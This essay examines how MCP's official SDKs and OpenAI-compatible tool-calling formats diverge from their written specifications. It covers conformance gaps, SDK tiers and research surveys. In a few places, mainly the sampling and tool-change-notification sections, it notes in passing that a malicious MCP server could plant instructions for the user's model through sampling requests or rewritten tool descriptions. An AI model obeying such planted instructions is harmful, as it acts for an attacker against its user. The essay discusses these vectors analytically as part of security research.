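In a small case from MCP, one SDK copied another's tolerance of an error. The case involves notifications, which are messages that need no answer, such as a notice to a server that the user's list of folders has changed. Over HTTP, the server must still return a status code, which under the June 2025 revision is either 202 ("accepted") with no body or an error code in the 400s.

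The official Python SDK includes a test, `test_non_compliant_notification_response`, in which the SDK's client sends a notification to a mock server that returns 204 ("no content"). The test passes if the client raises no error. According to a comment, some servers wrongly return such codes, and the client ignores them for now, "aligning behaviour w/ the TS SDK".

The first four steps all appear here on a small scale. The TypeScript SDK was early and has the most downloads. The specification defines which codes servers should return but not how clients should handle a wrong one. Some servers return 204, probably because their authors tested with tolerant clients and saw nothing go wrong. The Python SDK's programmers then matched the TypeScript SDK's behavior. A new client that accepted only 202 would now fail with servers that return 204, even though those servers work with both main SDKs.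 The test's author labels the 204 reply "non-SDK behavior", although the rule it breaks is in the specification.

This case matters little because 204 also signals success. The Python client is stricter when a program is waiting for an answer. Neighbouring tests require it to report an error if a server replies to a request with plain text or invalid JSON, because the program might otherwise wait until it timed out.

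The Python SDK's maintainers have also changed their code to follow the specification. According to Model Context Protocol's record of changes to the SDK, a fix in January 2026 made servers return 404 instead of 400 for an unknown session ID. Under the rules then in force, a 404 meant that the session had ended and the client should start another, whereas a 400 meant only that something was wrong with the request.

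### Features that few clients supported

Implementers can also change a specification by not implementing parts of it. In 2026, MCP's maintainers deprecated three features called roots, sampling and logging. Roots let a client tell a server which folders to work in. Sampling lets a server request text from the client's model, so the server doesn't need its own. Logging lets a server send the client a record of events.

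Low client support was a large part of the reason for dropping roots and sampling from the Model Context Protocol, but *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (SEP-2577) also gives other reasons. Servers were free to ignore roots, and an ordinary tool argument can name a folder more clearly. Sampling was hard to build because the client had to handle human approval, model selection and security, and a server can call a model company's API directly. SEP-2577 makes its specific case against logging without relying on adoption, arguing that established logging tools do the job better and that the feature isn't worth its complexity.

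The proposal also considers turning the three features into optional extensions, but rejects the idea because many clients and servers already implement them. That reason seems inconsistent with the complaint about low adoption. The two claims could both be true if the SDKs support a feature but most applications built on them never enable it.

The dates in the Model Context Protocol's list of proposals suggest that the maintainers changed their minds about sampling quickly. A proposal that added tools to sampling, making it more capable but harder to implement, is dated 30 September 2025. The proposal to deprecate sampling is dated 14 April 2026, less than seven months later.

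The move to a stateless protocol may have contributed, although the proposal doesn't mention it. Sampling and roots originally relied on requests from the server to the client, which a connection under the July 2026 revision can't carry. Model Context Protocol's guide to the Python SDK warns that the old sampling call now fails on such a connection. But Model Context Protocol's *Sampling and roots* describes both features as working in every version that the SDK supports, presumably because a server can now put its request in a reply. The stateless design therefore made old code obsolete but didn't force the maintainers to drop the features.

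Low adoption is also an imperfect measure of what developers wanted. Server authors had little reason to use sampling while few hosts supported it, and host makers had little reason to support it while few servers used it. A few large hosts could have broken this deadlock by supporting sampling, but their makers may have had good reasons not to, since sampling lets a malicious server send instructions to the user's model.

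The Python SDK's programmers then used the library to push developers to stop using deprecated features. Python normally hides deprecation warnings unless they arise in the program that the user runs directly, so developers can miss them for years. The SDK instead uses a class of warning that Python shows by default wherever it arises.

### Merit or an early start

Some people see nothing wrong with one implementation becoming dominant. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* quotes Jim Zemlin, executive director of the Linux Foundation, who pointed to Kubernetes as evidence that "dominance emerges from merit and not vendor control". Google released Kubernetes, a program that runs software across many machines, in 2014. It overtook the older Mesos and Docker's competing Swarm, and in 2017 Docker announced support for Kubernetes too.

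There is a good case for this view. More people find bugs in a widely used library, and developers who share it avoid the confusion that modem users faced. Implementers also sometimes know better than the people who wrote the specification. BGP, which networks use to exchange routes, once required a network to reset its connection after an invalid update. A reset discards the good routes along with the bad one, and many operators instead treated only the affected route as withdrawn. Thomson and Schinazi recount that a later standard adopted this practice and gave precise rules for it.

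An early start can also make an implementation the standard, even without merit or vendor control. In the table above, nobody controls the market, yet the worse design wins if it starts with 70 applications. One sign of merit is that a newcomer overtakes an established rival, as Kubernetes overtook Mesos, though Google's reputation probably helped. Another is which design companies choose for private systems in which they run both the client and the server. They gain less from matching everyone else, so their choice depends more on the quality of the design.

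An implementation that dominates on merit can also spread poor details, because developers adopt a library as a whole, including its accidental features. Hayes attributed the success of its escape sequence to proven reliability, while Slater attributed it to software written for the most popular modem. Each explanation holds for a different part of the design. The pauses were better than the alternative without them, as the ping attack showed. The letters `AT` were arbitrary, and rivals needed them only because existing software used them. Engineers starting again might well keep the pauses and BGP's gentler error rule, but they would have no reason to keep the `-webkit-` names or an unexplained 204.

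Kubernetes is also an imperfect comparison for a protocol because it is a program, and most companies that offer it distribute largely the same code. MCP is supposed to let separately written programs work together, so the quality of its most popular SDK matters less than whether developers can build compatible programs without it.

OpenAI's Apps SDK, which lets other companies' applications run inside ChatGPT, is a more relevant precedent. It worked with MCP servers but, according to *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, added poorly documented client-side requirements that OpenAI didn't intend for other platforms. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-source project MCP-UI then proposed a shared extension, MCP Apps, which is now final, so rivals can build the feature from a public specification. The essay says the companies have a good record of sharing such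 features so far, but that nothing guarantees they will continue.

The evidence that developers adopted MCP's main SDKs on merit is weak. The TypeScript and Python libraries came from the protocol's creator and had no established rivals. Go offers a better test because mcp-go, an outside library, existed before the official SDK. If Go developers move to the official SDK, an early start can't be the reason, though its official status might be.

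## Tool-calling formats copied from one company's API

Before an MCP host can offer tools to a model, it has to describe them in the format the model's maker chose. OpenAI's format is the most widely copied. Like Hayes's modem commands, it spread because so much software already used it. For two and a half years, nobody published a specification for how other companies should implement it.

### One call in two formats

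A model reads text, so the list of tools has to become text too. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the company's servers insert the definitions into the system message (the instructions that precede a conversation) in a syntax that OpenAI trained the model on. Developers pay for the definitions as input but send them as ordinary JSON. In Chat Completions, the interface that OpenAI opened to developers in March 2023, a weather tool looks like this:

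```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "function": {
    "name": "weather_current",
    "description": "Get the current weather for a city",
    "parameters": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "location": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["location"]
    }
  }
}
```

If the model decides to use the tool, its reply contains a call:

```json
{
  "id": "call_81",
  "type": "function",
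  "function": {
    "name": "weather_current",
    "arguments": "{\"location\": \"Lisbon\"}"
  }
}
```

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a flatter form for the same call:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_81",
  "name": "weather_current",
  "input": { "location": "Lisbon" }
}
```

A program that translates between the two has to handle at least these differences:

| | OpenAI, Chat Completions | Anthropic |
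|---|---|---|
| Schema of the inputs | `parameters`, inside `function` | `input_schema` |
| Place of the call | A `tool_calls` list, separate from the text | A block in `content`, alongside the text |
| Arguments | A string containing JSON | A JSON object |
| Sign that the model wants a tool | `finish_reason` is `tool_calls` | `stop_reason` is `tool_use` |
| Result | A message with the role `tool` | A `tool_result` block in a new user message |
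| Failed call | No special field | `is_error` |

Renaming fields is easy, but translating the arguments takes more care. A model can write a string that isn't valid JSON, and a translator that needs an object must then repair the string or reject the call. Failed calls are also awkward to translate, because MCP's `isError` has a direct counterpart in Anthropic's format but not in OpenAI's, where the host has to explain the failure in the text of the result.

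A 2025 version of Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* describes another mismatch, in how the two formats handled system messages. OpenAI's format allowed them anywhere in a conversation, but Anthropic's allowed only one, at the start, so the translator moved them all there. An instruction that a developer added at the tenth message would then apply from the first.

Some features need a workaround. For example, an application can use OpenAI's format to request an answer that fits a certain schema. The translation program LiteLLM converts the request to Anthropic's equivalent setting if the Claude model has one. Otherwise, it defines a tool with that schema and forces the model to call it.

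### How the format spread

OpenAI added function calling to Chat Completions in June 2023. At first, developers listed their tools in a field named `functions`, and a reply could contain only one call. Five months later, OpenAI introduced the `tools` field and allowed several calls per reply. One example in OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* still uses `functions`.

Rivals had a practical reason to accept the same messages. Many applications already used OpenAI's library, which lets a developer set the server's address. If a rival's server accepted the same requests, a customer could switch by changing the address, the access key and the model name. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, included a compatible server when it came out in June 2023. Ollama, which runs models on personal computers, added one in February 2024, and Google did the same for its Gemini models that November.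 Anthropic also offers one for Claude.

Providers began to call these servers "OpenAI-compatible", although no standards body had defined the term and a server didn't have to pass any test to be called that. In October 2025, the Internet-Draft *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2025) described a newer OpenAI interface, the Responses API, as the reference interface and "a de facto standard". Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, so this is its authors' opinion and not the IETF's. The draft's March 2026 version warns that compatible providers still differ in capabilities and limits, which each application has to handle.

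### What compatibility leaves open

A server compatible with OpenAI's API usually handles a simple tool call correctly. Problems arise where the API behaves in ways that the server's developers may not have noticed or chosen to copy.

When a server streams a reply, the client has to join the fragments of the tool call's arguments and detect when the model has finished. In an unofficial coding project, a developer called uk0 (2026) reported that some compatible servers ended replies containing a tool call with the reason `stop`, which normally means that the model has finished. As a result, the project's client never ran the tool, and the user saw no error. The developer fixed this by making the client treat any reply containing a call as a request for a tool, whatever reason the server gave. This is one developer's report and doesn't show how common the fault is.

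Parallel calls raise a similar problem. Developers can limit OpenAI's models to one call at a time by setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false. If a compatible server ignores the field, an application written for one call may receive several. Even OpenAI's own models don't all behave the same way, because OpenAI turns off strict mode for those calls when a fine-tuned model makes several in one turn.

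Strict mode is meant to guarantee that a tool call's arguments match the tool's schema. In its native format, Anthropic does this by limiting the model at each step to text that keeps the output valid. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* calls this grammar-constrained sampling. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible endpoint ignores the `strict` field, so the arguments may not follow the schema. Anthropic documents this, but an application that relied on strict mode instead of checking the arguments itself would lose that safeguard by switching to the endpoint.

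Error codes can change after rivals have copied them. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company separated two kinds of failure on 2 September. A customer whose traffic rises too fast can now get status 429 with the code `slow_down`, and an overloaded model returns 503 with `server_is_overloaded`. A program that uses these codes to decide when to retry may not recognise errors from a compatible server that still follows the earlier behaviour.

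### The Responses API and Open Responses

OpenAI launched the Responses API in March 2025. It replaces the list of messages in Chat Completions with a list of items, in which messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results are separate objects. Tool definitions no longer have an inner `function` object. The same tool can also behave differently on the two APIs because their defaults differ. If a developer leaves out `strict`, Chat Completions doesn't enforce the schema, whereas Responses enforces it if the schema is suitable and otherwise falls back to non-strict mode.

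OpenAI still supports Chat Completions, but GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, can call tools only through Responses. OpenAI also tells developers who adopt the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra to move their tool calls to Responses. Applications that use the older format still work with older models. Other companies' compatible servers are unaffected because they run their own models, so the format no longer depends on OpenAI.

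The newer format has a written specification, Open Responses. InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* (2026) reports that OpenAI released it on 15 January 2026 with the support of partners such as Hugging Face and Vercel. Open Responses' *Specification* uses MUST and SHOULD in their formal sense and settles several points that "OpenAI-compatible" left open. For example, it fixes the order of streaming events. It also lets a developer give the model a long list of tools but allow it to use only some of them, and requires the server to block calls to the others. Companies may add their own features, but must put the company's name in front of any new item type.

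OpenAI has since handed the project to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which also hosts MCP and A2A. The AAIF (2026) announced the transfer on 22 October. Under Open Responses' *Technical Charter* (2026), adopted the day before, the maintainers form the initial steering committee and decide by majority vote if they can't reach consensus. The charter's mission statement still describes a specification "built on the OpenAI Responses API".

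The project's front page lists Nvidia, Amazon's AWS, Databricks, Ollama and vLLM among its backers, but neither Anthropic nor Google. Developers can still reach those two companies' models in the shared format through intermediaries. In *What Open Responses changes for AI developers*, Jones gives the example of Databricks, which accepts Open Responses requests for Claude and Gemini and translates them into each company's own format. Translation is still needed, but Databricks does it once for all its customers.

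### Whether the text leads or follows

In January 2026, a developer's essay, *From OpenAI Responses API to OpenResponses* (2026), called the Responses API a "de-facto reference implementation" and Open Responses an emerging specification. The project's record since then fits that description, as its *Changelog* (2026) lists only two versions, from 15 January and 24 April. The main addition in April was support for WebSockets, which keep a connection open so that an agent can send only what is new at each step.

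OpenAI had designed this feature for its own product. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets* explains that OpenAI compared WebSockets with gRPC and chose WebSockets partly because they fitted its existing architecture. The history of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows that by 3 March the company had already deleted the first version of its WebSocket client in favour of a second (OpenAI, 2026). The specification followed seven weeks later, with wording very similar to that of OpenAI's *WebSocket Mode*. After a failed turn, "the service evicts" the saved state in *WebSocket Mode*, and "the server MUST evict" it in the specification. The specification also limits every connection to 60 minutes, which looks more like one company's operating limit than a rule all servers need to share.

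Smaller details also support this. The specification's table of errors calls a malformed request `invalid_request`, but its example uses `invalid_request_error`, the name OpenAI's service uses. OpenAI's service also seems to break the naming rule for new item types. Its function-calling guide mentions an item called `tool_search_call`, which doesn't start with the company's name, and neither version of the specification records the addition of tool search.

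The specification is still useful, since an outsider can now build a server from it. But so far it has followed OpenAI's service. If the committee adopted a feature that OpenAI's product lacked, or if OpenAI changed its product to match the specification, that would suggest the relationship was changing.

### Kimi models and the service that grades their hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, uses its own service as the standard of correctness for other companies that host its Kimi models. Any company can host them because Moonshot publishes their weights. According to Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users kept reporting odd benchmark scores, many of them caused by wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. Moonshot then found widespread differences between its service and other hosts, and users could not tell a weak model from a badly run one.

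Its K2 Vendor Verifier tests tool calls in four steps:

1. Moonshot sends a fixed set of conversations, each with a list of tools, to its own service and records the replies.
2. A tester sends the same conversations to another host.
3. A script compares the conversations in which each service called a tool. The result is the "trigger similarity".
4. The script also checks what share of the host's calls have arguments that fit the tool's schema.

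Trigger similarity is an F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). TP counts the conversations in which both the host and Moonshot called a tool, FP those in which only the host did, and FN those in which only Moonshot did. *Vendor Verifier*, an adaptation by other developers, gives sample output comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o with recorded replies from a Kimi model. Across 2,000 conversations, TP was 510, FP 475 and FN 173, so the score was 1,020 / 1,668, or 61%. The score measures how closely a model's decisions match Kimi's, whether or not Kimi's were right. All 475 of GPT-4o's extra calls therefore lowered its score, though some may have been sensible.

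Disagreement is better evidence of a fault if the host runs the same model, but it isn't proof, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Moonshot set the threshold for its K2 Thinking model at 73%, presumably to allow for this. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results of 15 November 2025 list 1,958 tool calls by Moonshot's main service, 1,984 by its faster Turbo service and 1,703 by the American host Fireworks. All the calls fitted their schemas, but Fireworks made 13% fewer than Moonshot's main service.

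Neither score measures whether the host called the right tool with the right values, so a host that looked up the weather in Porto instead of Lisbon would currently lose no points. The version of *K2-Vendor-Verifier* in EvalScope, an open-source testing toolkit, keeps Moonshot's complete calls so that later metrics could compare their contents.

The company that sets the standard can also be partly at fault. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer used the verifier to find out why tool calling worked less well on vLLM than on Moonshot's service. Part of the fix was to download newer chat templates, the scripts that turn messages and tool definitions into the text a model reads. These templates come with the Kimi models, so a host could follow the published files exactly and still fall short of Moonshot's service.

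Moonshot released a broader Kimi Vendor Verifier with its K2.6 model. It first checks that the host enforces the right sampling settings, then tests image reading, mathematics, tool calls and programming. Moonshot's service scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest. Contest problems have correct answers that don't depend on Moonshot's service, so the mathematics test could catch an error in the service itself. The tool-calling test still compares hosts with Moonshot. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each, which is too much for most users. Moonshot has promised a public leaderboard.

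### The price of a private reference

Outsiders can't inspect or copy a company's running service the way engineers can with a speech codec's fixed C code. They can record its replies, as Moonshot does for its verifier, which at least gives every host the same target. But the recording also preserves any mistakes in those replies.

OpenAI's service has had such mistakes. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the service encoded images for them and advised affected customers to repeat their tests. Anyone who had used the service as the reference for correct image handling during those three days would have been relying on faulty behaviour.

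OpenAI's documentation doesn't always settle how its API is supposed to behave. According to one version of its migration guide, models from GPT-5.4 onward can't call tools through Chat Completions if the developer sets reasoning effort to `none`. According to another version, they can call tools only with `none`. The second rule is probably right, since sample code in the first version sets `none` and offers the model a tool. But a developer can confirm this only by sending a request, and OpenAI could later change the behaviour.

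OpenAI announces many changes, and it gave a year's notice before it shut down another interface, the Assistants API, in August 2026. Such notice helps its customers more than the makers of compatible servers, who have to work out for themselves which changes to copy.

In return, users got working compatibility within months. A committee that met in June 2023 would have had to standardise tool calling before developers knew that models would make several calls at once or reason between calls. OpenAI changed the format that November and redesigned it in 2025. A standard begun in 2023 might well have been out of date before anyone finished it, and developers would meanwhile have needed a separate connector for each company.

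That is a strong argument against starting with a committee, but a written specification doesn't need one. OpenAI could have published rules and recorded examples for other companies' servers as early as 2023, and revised them whenever the product changed. It had little reason to, because its competitors would have benefited most. The hosts and open-source projects that copied the format had more to gain, and they could have written down a common subset themselves. Even a short specification could have required servers to reject requests for strict mode that they couldn't honour.

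## Conformance and how far the official MCP code follows the specification

For years nobody could test whether a server was "OpenAI-compatible", because no document defined the term. MCP has had a specification since its release, so people can compare its SDKs with the text rule by rule. Researchers who did this in 2026 all found rules that the official code doesn't enforce. Their totals range from 13 gaps in one SDK to more than a thousand across ten SDKs, mostly because they counted different things.

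### The conformance gap

A conformance gap is a requirement in the specification that an implementation does not enforce. Sun and colleagues, whose program MCPGuard searches for such gaps, define an SDK's whole set of them with a formula. In slightly simpler notation:

Gap = (S \ V) ∪ (B \ V)

S is the set of rules in the schema, B the set of behavioural rules in the prose, and V the set of rules the SDK enforces. The backslash removes one set from another, and ∪ combines the two remainders.

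Each rule in S consists of a message type, a place in the message, a kind of rule and an expected value. Kinds of rule include requiring a field to be present, a number to fall within a range, or a string to be a valid web address.

For example, a server that uses sampling, the now deprecated way to request text from the client's model, can set `costPriority` to state how much a low price should count when the client chooses the model. The schema limits the value to between 0 and 1, but the Python SDK declares it as an optional decimal number with no limits. Sun and colleagues set it to 1001, and the SDK accepted it. The range rule is in S but not in V, so it belongs to the gap.

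The harm depends on what the host application does next. Suppose it rates one model 0.4 for cheapness and 0.9 for intelligence, and another 0.9 and 0.3. It multiplies each rating by the server's priority for that quality and adds up the results. With both priorities at 1, the more intelligent model scores higher, 1.3 to 1.2. Raising the cost priority to 1001 puts the cheaper model ahead, about 901 to 401, and intelligence hardly affects the result. A host that checks the range itself or ignores the field is unaffected.

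Rules in the specification's prose often concern a sequence of messages, which can be invalid even when each message is valid. For example, a server must not send an elicitation request (a question to the user) that uses a web link to a client that supports elicitation only through forms. Sun and colleagues describe an SDK function that checked whether the client supported elicitation, but not which kind.

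An SDK can have a gap without anyone breaking the specification. Many rules apply to "servers" or "clients", so an application can comply by adding a check that its library lacks. If a rule only restricts what the sender may send, a receiver that accepts an invalid number may not have violated anything either. A count of gaps therefore measures how much checking the SDK leaves to its users.

### MCPGuard's findings in two SDKs

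Sun and colleagues tested version 1.26.0 of the Python SDK and version 1.29.0 of the TypeScript SDK, and finished by 10 July 2026. MCPGuard works in three steps:

1. It extracts the rules for individual fields from the schema and compares them with the checks in the SDK's own message types. This step needs no AI.
2. It extracts 485 rules from the prose, finds functions in the SDK that seem relevant to each, and asks the language model GPT-5.5 three times whether the code omits the rule.
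3. It tries to refute every suspected gap, by reading more of the source code or by running a message that breaks the rule through the real SDK.

The third step removed many false alarms, leaving 27 of the 44 suspected gaps from the schema and only five of the 39 from the prose. In one case, the language model had flagged a gap because a function never checked whether the session had started, but an outer layer of the SDK made that check and rejected the test message with an error.

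| Missing check | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Format of a web address or other URI | 3 | 12 |
| Format of a URI template | 2 | 2 |
| Encoding of binary data | 2 | 0 |
| Range of a number | 3 | 0 |
| Presence of a required field | 1 | 2 |
| Rules in the prose | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 19 |

Seven of these gaps occur in both SDKs, so the 32 findings amount to 25 different missing checks. Most are format checks. A programmer who turns the schema into Python or TypeScript types can easily write "string" where the schema has "string in the form of a URI", and valid messages will still work. Missing checks for required fields can be harder to notice, because the SDK may fill in a default value, and the application then can't tell that the sender left the field out.

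Both SDKs passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's official conformance suite. They also passed every required check in a separate suite from Yaw Labs, with grades of 96 and 94. Neither suite exposed any of the 32 findings. Both suites test a running server from outside and mostly send it valid messages, so they rarely show how it handles invalid ones. An official SDK used as the test client may also block invalid values before they reach the server.

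The SDKs' developers reproduced and confirmed the findings, and Sun and colleagues are withholding the details until there are fixes. The findings apply to the November 2025 revision of the specification. Both SDKs have since moved to version 2, which supports the stateless July 2026 revision, but MCPGuard's published results don't cover version 2. The older versions still matter because the maintainers promised to keep repairing them for a time. Model Context Protocol's *Beta SDKs for the 2026-07-28 MCP Spec Release Candidate Are Here* (2026) told developers that existing servers would keep working and that they could move to version 2 on their own schedule.

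### Whether servers inherit the gaps

If an SDK lacks a check, servers built with it may lack the check too. Sun and colleagues looked for such missing checks in 32 public servers from companies including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. They used a plain HTTP client so that no SDK on their side could block the bad values.

The handshake at the start of a session let a client give the addresses of its website and icon. The researchers put a malformed address in each field, and all 32 servers accepted both. They then asked each server for a resource, such as a document, using a malformed identifier. Eleven servers didn't offer that operation, 15 rejected the identifier, five searched for the resource and reported that they couldn't find it, and one accepted the request.

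The result for the two addresses is what inheritance would produce, but it doesn't show that inheritance was the cause. A server has little reason to read the address of a client's icon, so one written without any SDK might well ignore the field and give the same result. The test had no comparison group of such servers. Sun and colleagues also identify the 32 servers only as built in TypeScript, which doesn't establish which library each one uses.

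A simple experiment could settle the question. A researcher could install one open-source server, send it a malformed address, add the missing check to the server's copy of the SDK, and send the address again. If the server then rejected the address, the SDK was responsible.

The resource requests are more informative because a server has to use the identifier. Most servers rejected the bad one, which Sun and colleagues attributed to checks in the individual deployments. So a server can inherit a gap from its SDK and still reject a bad value in the code that uses it.

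### 275 clauses in ten SDKs

*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) covers all ten official SDKs. It divides the June 2025 revision of the specification into 275 clauses: 59 unconditional MUSTs, 78 MUSTs that apply only under some condition, and 138 clauses with SHOULD, MAY or similar words. The paper classes only the unconditional MUSTs, 21.5% of the clauses, as mandatory and the rest as optional.

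That understates what the specification requires. A rule for servers that use HTTP is conditional, but any server that uses HTTP must follow it. According to Model Context Protocol, every official SDK supports both local and remote connections, so the programmers can't treat the rules for remote connections as optional. If all the MUSTs are counted, about half of the clauses are binding on somebody.

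The researchers' program lists the function calls in an SDK and the conditions under which they run. A language model then reads the relevant code and judges whether the SDK implements each clause of the specification. The model made 2,750 judgments, at a total cost of $542, and reported 1,270 omissions. Human experts reviewed 20 of the reported omissions in each SDK and upheld 86% overall, but only 65% for Python and 75% for TypeScript. Multiplying each SDK's count by the share upheld for that SDK gives a total of about 1,100 omissions.

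In Yang and colleagues' figures, the ten SDKs omit unconditional MUSTs about as often as other clauses. This doesn't support their view that SDK programmers follow the core rules and skip what the optional wording lets them skip. The SDKs had 590 chances to omit an unconditional MUST, and the program reports 275 omissions, or 47%. They had 2,160 chances to omit one of the other clauses, and the rows of the paper's table add up to 995 omissions, or 46%. (The printed total is 1,015, apparently an addition error.) Most of the omitted clauses are optional only because most clauses in the specification are. The 47% also doesn't show that programmers disregard binding rules, since many clauses may be the application's job and not the library's.

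### The missing tool-change notification

The researchers' main example is the clause that a server SHOULD notify the client when its list of tools changes, if the server has declared that it can. The TypeScript SDK sent this notification automatically when a server updated a tool. The Python SDK had a function for sending it, `send_tool_list_changed`, but the SDK's function for adding tools never called it, so a server's author had to call it separately.

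Yang and colleagues present this as a security hole because a malicious server could rewrite a tool's description to include instructions for the model, and the client would get no warning. But if the SDK sent the notification automatically, a malicious server's owner could delete that line of code, so no server library can provide the protection. The omission mostly hurts honest servers, whose clients may keep using an old list of tools. To catch malicious changes, a client has to compare the descriptions itself. MCP's security team accepted the report in mild terms, replying that "servers should declare this as a best practice".

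The same weakness affects the study's largest claim. To separate security risks from ordinary bugs, a second program checked whether omitting a clause would let an attacker control a message's content or timing. It marked 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as exploitable. Nearly every rule in a message protocol restricts one or the other, so almost any omission will meet that test, and the results don't help maintainers decide which omissions to fix first.

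The maintainers' labels separate serious problems from minor ones much better than the researchers' filter does. One clause forbids clients from sending a server any access token that the server's own authorization service didn't issue. The Python client checked only that a token existed and hadn't expired, so it might send one server a token meant for another. The maintainers labelled this P0, their most urgent priority. Another clause recommends letting users configure how often programs send pings, but the Python SDK had no such setting. The maintainers labelled this P3, which they use for rare cases and things that would be nice to have. The researchers' filter had marked both problems as exploitable.

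Yang and colleagues submitted 26 reports, and maintainers acknowledged 20 of them, five as high priority. This is good evidence that the program finds real omissions, but it is weaker evidence about the other 1,200 or so, because 20 of the 26 reports concerned the Python SDK, which had only 93 of the omissions. The public reports also left out any method of attack, so the maintainers agreed only that a clause was missing, not that anyone could exploit the omission.

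### Arcade's survey of servers

*Rules Are Not Suggestions* (Dreyer, 2026), the largest survey, covered 41,924 finished servers with 218,410 tools. Dreyer reported the results in slides for an MCP developers' conference in April 2026. One of his company's programs scanned source code, and another tested running servers. Only 6% of the servers met every requirement, 9% failed one check, and 85% failed two or more.

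Dreyer is a founding engineer at Arcade, which sells hosting, user authorization and evaluation tools for MCP servers. The company benefits if customers believe that most servers are badly made. That is a reason to check what the figures include, though it doesn't make them wrong.

| Check | Servers failing | Force of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the `Origin` header, which shows what website a request came from | Over 80% | MUST |
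| Publish the address of the authorization service | 67% | SHOULD, later MUST |
| Send a `WWW-Authenticate` header, which shows the client how to log in | 24% | MUST |
| Return status 401 to a client that hasn't logged in | 22% | MUST |

According to Dreyer, in June 2025 the specification recommended that servers publish the address of the authorization service, and that November it made this a requirement. A server that was acceptable in the summer could fail the following spring without having changed. The 94% figure also doesn't show how serious the failures are. If a server has to follow 20 unrelated rules and has a 90% chance of following each, it has a 12% chance of following all of them. One rule with a failure rate above 80% accounts for most of the total.

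Dreyer also reports that 73% of the servers use one of three frameworks, and concludes that fixing those would fix the ecosystem. His best evidence is that about a fifth of the tools had no usable schema for their inputs, which he traces partly to libraries that fail without an error. If a developer correctly described a tool's inputs with a TypeScript construct called `discriminatedUnion`, the TypeScript SDK dropped the description and published an empty schema. This is stronger evidence that servers inherit faults from their libraries than the results from the 32 probed servers, because the mechanism is known.

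Repairing the frameworks would do less for authorization. The first revision of MCP had no authorization rules, so server authors had users paste in an access key, which takes the programmer three simple steps. OAuth, which came later, lets users log in with an existing account but takes about twice as many steps. Only about 22% of servers built for the revisions that include OAuth use it. A framework can make OAuth easier to implement, as Dreyer recommends, but authors who are content with keys still have to decide to switch.

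### Deciding what has failed

A missing check, a weak rule and a researcher's mistake can all end up in the same total. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, try to keep them apart. They translate a protocol's rules into a formal model, have a program search the model for sequences of events that break one of 11 security principles, and then replay those sequences on real SDKs. They sort the results into five classes of failure, which also fit cases that the other groups found:

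| Class | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC-FAIL | The text permits something unsafe | A2A doesn't limit which powers an agent may pass on when it delegates a task |
| IMPL-FAIL | The text forbids it, but the code allows it | The Python SDK accepts a cost priority of 1001 |
| BOTH-FAIL | The text is weak and the code is unsafe | The text only recommends configurable pings, and the Python SDK had no setting for them |
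| MODEL-FAIL | The researchers' model of the protocol is wrong | GPT-5.5 overlooked the outer layer that checked the session |
| AMBIGUITY-FAIL | The text has more than one reasonable reading | ANP, a protocol for negotiation between agents, is vague about how a session ends |

They also record whether each principle matches a MUST or a SHOULD in the specification, or comes only from their own list. A company can then report a broken MUST as a fault and propose the rest as improvements. Arcade's survey would be more useful if it made the same distinction.

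Some cases are hard to classify. MCP requires servers to sanitize the output of their tools, but the reference SDK does no sanitizing, which Zheng and Zhang count as a failure to conform. The rule applies to servers, however, and a library can't identify which sentences in a web page or a customer record are dangerous. It is therefore debatable whether the SDK has failed to conform or has left sanitizing to server developers, the only people who can do it. Zheng and Zhang describe their findings as preliminary and are withholding the details while they report faults to the maintainers, so their paper doesn't show how many failures fall into each class.

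### SDK tiers

MCP's maintainers use the conformance tests to rank the official SDKs. Model Context Protocol published the first ranking on 23 February 2026, a month after the tests came out. It did so under a proposal numbered SEP-1730, before any of the studies above appeared. The current requirements, from Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, include these:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
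| Conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| New features | Before the revision comes out | Within six months | No commitment |
| Critical bugs | Fixed within 7 days | Fixed within two weeks | No commitment |
| Stable release | Required | At least one | Not required |

If any test fails continuously for four weeks on a Tier 1 SDK's latest stable release, the working group in charge may move the SDK to a lower tier. The conformance percentage excludes disputed tests, experimental features, extensions, and tests that the maintainers have marked as pending or skipped.

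A perfect score means little if the tests don't keep up with the specification. In April, Dreyer complained that the suite had no tests for three of the most common failures in his survey, including one involving the `Origin` header, and that few developers had heard of the suite.

### Required tests for each new rule

The maintainers had already drafted a remedy, SEP-2484, in March. It applies to any proposal that changes behaviour another program can observe. Such a proposal already needed a reference implementation, and Model Context Protocol explains in SEP-2484 why that wasn't enough: a working example in TypeScript shows one valid interpretation but tells a Rust programmer little about whether their own code is right. The sponsor of a proposal must now also ensure three things before it becomes Final:

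1. The official suite includes a test scenario for the proposal.
2. A file maps every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal to a check, or gives a reason for leaving it out.
3. The reference implementation passes the scenario.

For example, one proposal added HTTP headers that let a company's network route an MCP request without reading its contents. The proposal's file maps the rule that servers reject invalid headers to the check `sep-2243-server-reject-invalid-headers`. The file excludes the recommendation that clients log a warning about certain faulty tools, because a tester can't see the client's log.

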